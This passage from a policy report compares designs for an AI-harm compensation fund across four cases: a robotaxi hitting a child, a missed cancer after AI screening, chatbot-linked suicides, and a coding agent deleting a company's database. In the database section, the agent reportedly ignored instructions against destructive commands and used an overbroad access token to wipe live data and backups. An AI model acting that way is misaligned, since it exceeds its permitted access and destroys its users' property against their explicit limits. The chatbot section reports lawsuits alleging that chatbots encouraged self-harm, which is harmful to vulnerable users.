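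| Litigation | Low: only the wording is open to dispute | High: off-table claims turn on judgement | Medium: losers challenge the scores | Medium: few disputes, but with a lot at stake | High: firms resist repayment |
| Cost | Low: about $1,000 a decision | Medium: inquiries cost about $20,000 each | High: every claim needs three experts | Low per claim in large groups | High: the fund pays for many unrelated harms |

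These ratings can change with the type of harm. Paying first would produce many false awards for missed tumours, but few for purchases that appear in an agent's log.

### A child hit by a driverless car

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told the road-safety agency, NHTSA, the same day and filed its formal report on day 5. The agency opened an investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution", according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

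At first, most of the detail came from Waymo. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) quotes the company's account that the girl came from behind a double-parked SUV and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. On day 39, federal accident investigators published preliminary findings from video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes the SUV as one of several vehicles queuing at a stop sign and does not mention double parking. The NTSB does not appear to have published a probable cause since then.

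Whether the car caused the injury depends on which human driver it is compared with. If it braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A human who started braking half a second later would have covered that distance before slowing at all and hit the girl at 17 mph. But if the same driver had been doing 10 mph because children were arriving at school, the car would have almost stopped by the time it reached her. The automated system may therefore have reacted faster than a human but driven less cautiously.

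*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1957 American case about a pedestrian who crossed inappropriately. The court reasoned that even an efficient driver is not a mechanical robot that can avoid every such accident. A programme could hold a robot driver to a higher standard, but it would have to state this in the table.

| | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 300 |
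|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Waymo's notice that its car hit a child | Formal report and Waymo's account of the speeds | Preliminary federal findings, but no probable cause |
| Table only | Pays if there is a record of the injury | Considers any rebuttal from Waymo | Award stands unless Waymo has rebutted it |
| Table plus inquiry | Same as table only | Same as table only | Same as table only |
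| Expert score | No decision | Waits for sensor data | Probably pays, because a careful driver might well have gone slower |
| Certification | No decision | Considers testing how this version drives near schools | No decision without evidence of a wider fault |
| Pay first | Pays | Investigates | Charges Waymo if it finds the car at fault |

The table works best here because it pays compensation quickly and requires the company that holds the sensor data to show that a careful driver would probably have hit the girl too.

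Paying on involvement alone would have been a mistake in three other crashes last summer. In Dallas, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of a Waymo. The Waymo had detected him and slowed from 24 to about 5 mph, as Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*. He hit its left rear side and later died. In Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. In Miami Beach, a car hit a cyclist, and the bicycle slid into a stationary Waymo, according to another filing in The Machine Record.

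The illustrative table entry requires that the automated car "hit something", so it is arguable whether the entry covers the Dallas case, in which the man hit the car. The entry should exclude victims whom another vehicle threw into the automated car's path, unless the automated car made their injuries worse. With that exception, the entry would still cover the woman whom a Cruise robotaxi dragged about 20 feet in San Francisco in 2023, after another car knocked her in front of it.

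### A cancer missed after AI-assisted screening

The most relevant trial evidence for the woman with the missed tumour concerns interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Her cancer, diagnosed after 20 months, would probably count.

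The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is good evidence that AI did not make screening worse, but weaker evidence that AI improved it, because the researchers had not designed the trial to show an improvement (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

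These rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. All 82 women would pass an involvement test, so a fund that paid first would give them a total of $4.1 million because of a system that had probably not increased missed cancers. Some of the 82 may have had a tumour that a radiologist would have found without AI, but no one can tell from the trial which women these were.

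An official also needs to know how radiologists respond when the software is wrong. The Dratsch experiment described earlier found a large drop in accuracy, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists using a real product, with a different error rate and a patient's health at stake, might behave differently.

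Other experiments found smaller or more uneven effects:

- In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, incorrect feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students.
- In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alerts cut the share of healthy scans that inexperienced readers called normal from 63 to 23 per cent. The most experienced readers did not change. The study had only nine readers, and it tested false alarms rather than false reassurance.
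- In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong first reading if it came from AI instead of a human. Final accuracy was still lower with AI reading first (80.8 against 85 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms.

An official therefore cannot assume that a radiologist who saw a wrong rating followed it. A panel that tests the woman's scan should consist of radiologists about as experienced as the one who read it, and they should follow the same order of steps as her hospital does.

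The log also has to cover decisions about the patient's management, not only the reading of the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainees in breast imaging. The trainees changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly. A log that recorded only the classification would make the AI look harmless in those cases.

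The table below counts days from the hospital's report of the missed tumour and uses the evidence from the earlier example.

| | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Invoice shows that the hospital used the software | Log shows that the radiologist saw the rating first | Panel of radiologists puts the probability at 71% |
| Table only | Refuses, because 20 months exceeds the 18-month window | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |
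| Table plus inquiry | Opens an inquiry as a near miss | Makes an interim payment | Has paid in full |
| Expert score | No decision | "Possible" | Has paid in full |
| Certification | No decision | Tests the software version | Pays her if it has certified the fault and her group |
| Pay first | Pays | Investigates | Tries to recover the award from the software company |

Certification is the best design if many women have claims about the same version, but if she is the only claimant, she needs the individual inquiry. Under the table alone, she would not qualify because of a two-month difference, even though her evidence is unusually good.

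### A suicide after long chatbot use

Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm have multiplied in 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, 2026). On 13 and 14 October alone, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought it. The group had already filed about a dozen suits in California, where state courts are handling many of them together.

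The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states may be able to prove that without showing what caused any particular death, so a victory for them would not decide a family's claim.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed to settle several earlier suits brought by families, including one over the 2024 death of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. As with settled vaccine claims, nobody decided whether the product had caused the harm.

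A harm often has other possible causes besides AI. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that the chatbot deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His illness does not defeat the claim, since a chatbot can harm someone who is already ill. But an official would have to judge whether he would have attempted suicide without the chatbot.

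Research gives little help with that judgement. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people used a chatbot, and the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The experiment did not measure suicide. Heinz and colleagues (2025) found in a trial that Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression. Neither result shows how a general-purpose chatbot affects someone in a crisis.

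A trial could hardly measure the effect on suicide directly. At the world average of 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year, researchers would need about 870,000 people in each group for a year for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 50 per cent increase. A more practical study could compare people's conversations in the week before a suicide attempt with their conversations in earlier weeks. This would rule out fixed differences between people as an explanation, but a worsening illness could still cause both the conversations and the attempt.

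The following table is for an invented claim by a bereaved family.

| | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Conversations on the person's phone | The company's full log and medical records | Tests of the chatbot version and clinicians' reports, but no reliable estimate of the general risk |
| Table only | Refuses, because the table has no entry | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |
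| Table plus inquiry | Opens an inquiry | Makes an interim payment if causation is "possible" | Pays if the record shows that a reply changed what the person did |
| Expert score | No decision | "Cannot be assessed" | Could go either way, because experts may disagree |
| Certification | No decision | Tests how the version responds to people in crisis | May certify a dangerous fault, but not that it caused this death |
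| Pay first | Pays | Investigates | Has little chance of recovering the money |

Officials should decide claims like this individually, from the transcript. It might show that the person had decided to call a parent but dropped the plan after the chatbot argued against it. Most transcripts will probably be less clear, and many families will get no award.

Paying first would avoid that outcome but would be very expensive. By the earlier estimate, about 1,400 of ChatGPT's users would die by suicide each week even if chatbots had no effect. If the fund paid $50,000 for each death, it would spend $3.6 billion a year on deaths that chatbots had not caused.

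### A company's deleted database

In late April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task and deleted a storage volume to fix it, despite instructions not to run destructive commands. The deletion also removed the backups and led to a 30-hour outage, as Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports.

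The agent was not the only cause. According to Railway, the cloud provider, the agent found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. Its command to delete the volume took effect immediately, whereas a person using Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). PocketOS's founder put more weight on these surrounding systems than on the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

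The agent, the powerful token and the missing undo period are each but-for causes of the harm, but a fund can pay without choosing between them. Recovering the money would be harder because, as Eastland reports, there are few precedents on whether the developer or the user is responsible for a rogue agent.

The size of the loss also changed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not confirm that recovery was possible, according to an entry in the AI Incident Database. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands like the agent's. But the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a public incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, still lists "significant data loss". Incident registers need to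 review the size of a harm as well as its cause.

Day 300 falls in February 2027, so the last column is a projection.

| | Day 3 | Day 30 | Day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Record of the agent's command, but uncertain losses | Data recovered, and length of the outage known | Accounts showing the final cost |
| Table only | Refuses, because the agent entry covers only payments | Refusal stands | Refusal stands |
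| Table plus inquiry | Opens an inquiry if the loss looks large | Pays for the outage | Adjusts the award |
| Expert score | No decision | "Probable" | Has paid, after an unnecessary expert review |
| Certification | Opens a review | Certifies the event for PocketOS and its customers | Pays the rental businesses that lost money too |
| Pay first | Pays for the whole database | Finds that it has overpaid | Still arguing with several firms about repayment |

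Paying first is the best design for this case if the early payment covers only urgent costs, such as staff overtime. The agent's command is in the log, so proof of involvement is also strong proof of causation. A quick payment may also keep a small company open. Certification becomes useful if dozens of the rental businesses also file claims.

### Why the best design changes

The four cases call for different designs because proof that AI was used establishes more about the cause in some cases than in others. In the deleted database case, it is almost enough to establish the cause. In the car crash case, the main remaining dispute is what a careful driver would have done, and a table can assign the burden of proving that to the company. In the missed tumour case, the software contributes to harm through a radiologist's decisions, but researchers can measure how radiologists respond to it.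 In the suicide case, nobody can yet measure how people respond to the AI, so the decision depends entirely on the individual record. The choice of design also depends on the number of similar claims, because certification is worthwhile only when many claims raise the same question.

### A combined procedure

A fund can use all of these methods if it sends each claim to the right one early. This procedure covers injuries and financial losses but not job losses, which need a different kind of evidence.

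1. On day 1, an official orders the firms involved to preserve their records.
2. By day 7, the official makes a provisional finding and chooses a route. If a log shows that an agent took the harmful action without approval, the fund pays urgent costs of up to $5,000 at once and the rest when the loss is known.
3. If the claim meets a table entry, the fund pays by day 30 unless the firm rebuts the presumption with evidence about that particular case.
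4. If five or more claims concern the same version and a similar error, a separate team considers certification.
5. Other claims go to individual inquiry if they involve a death, a loss above $20,000 or a near miss. People with serious injuries and bereaved families can receive $5,000 once the finding is at least "possible".
6. Officials review open claims on days 30, 90 and 180, and may change the route each time. They decide on day 300 with the evidence they have. If no credible estimate exists, they close the claim as "cannot be assessed", without a full award, and reopen it if new evidence appears.

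Claimants would provide the date and nature of the harm, a record of the loss, some evidence of AI use, and details of any insurance payment or lawsuit. Within 14 days, the firm would supply the AI system's version, settings, input, output and warnings. If a person acted on the output, the firm would also report when they saw it and what they had decided before and after, including any change to a patient's treatment. For chatbots, officials would ask for the surrounding few days of conversation. A firm that failed to supply a required record would face the presumption about missing logs.

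The next table shows the estimated staff needed for 10,000 claims a year, assuming each person works 1,500 hours on cases. The volumes and hours are invented.

| Work | Number a year | Hours each | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided from the table or an agent's log | 7,000 | 9 | 42 |
| Claims in certified groups | 1,500 | 10 | 10 |
| Individual inquiries | 1,500 | 120 | 120 |
| Certification reviews | 15 | 1,500 | 15 |
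| Blind second decisions | 400 | 30 | 8 |
| Total | | | 195 |

At $150,000 per person, including overheads, the staff would cost about $29 million. Outside experts at $8,000 per inquiry would add $12 million. The total of $41 million is about four times the cost of running a table alone in the earlier example, but about a fifth of the cost of investigating every claim.

Individual inquiries take up more than 60 per cent of the staff, so a surge in them would quickly create a backlog like the vaccine programme's. The fund should check every month whether pending inquiries share a question that it could certify. It should also review each table entry once a year, and each certified version whenever the provider changes it.

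### Easy proof and urgent need

The most serious objection to this procedure is that it favours people whose harm is easy to prove. A company with a deleted database could be paid within a week, while a family that has lost a child waits up to 300 days and may then receive nothing beyond the first $5,000. The family has suffered far more, and its claim is weaker only because nobody knows enough about how chatbots affect people in a crisis.

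Better records would reduce this unfairness but not remove it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues concluded that even in the best case for a victim, where the company hands over its documentation, training data and logs, an expert could struggle to prove that a fault or defect in the AI system caused the damage. They were writing about liability law, and a fund that does not need to explain the model's error avoids part of this problem. But the fund still has to find out what the person would have done without the chatbot's reply, which company logs cannot show.

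The fund could lower the threshold for deaths, on the grounds that refusing a bereaved family is worse than refusing a business. But for suicides there is usually no credible estimate of the probability that AI was the cause, so there is nothing to compare with any threshold, and paying every family would bring back the $3.6 billion problem. Counselling and financial support for all bereaved families, whatever the cause of death, would meet their needs better. An AI fund cannot provide this support, and legislators should not treat the fund as a reason to cut public services that offer it.
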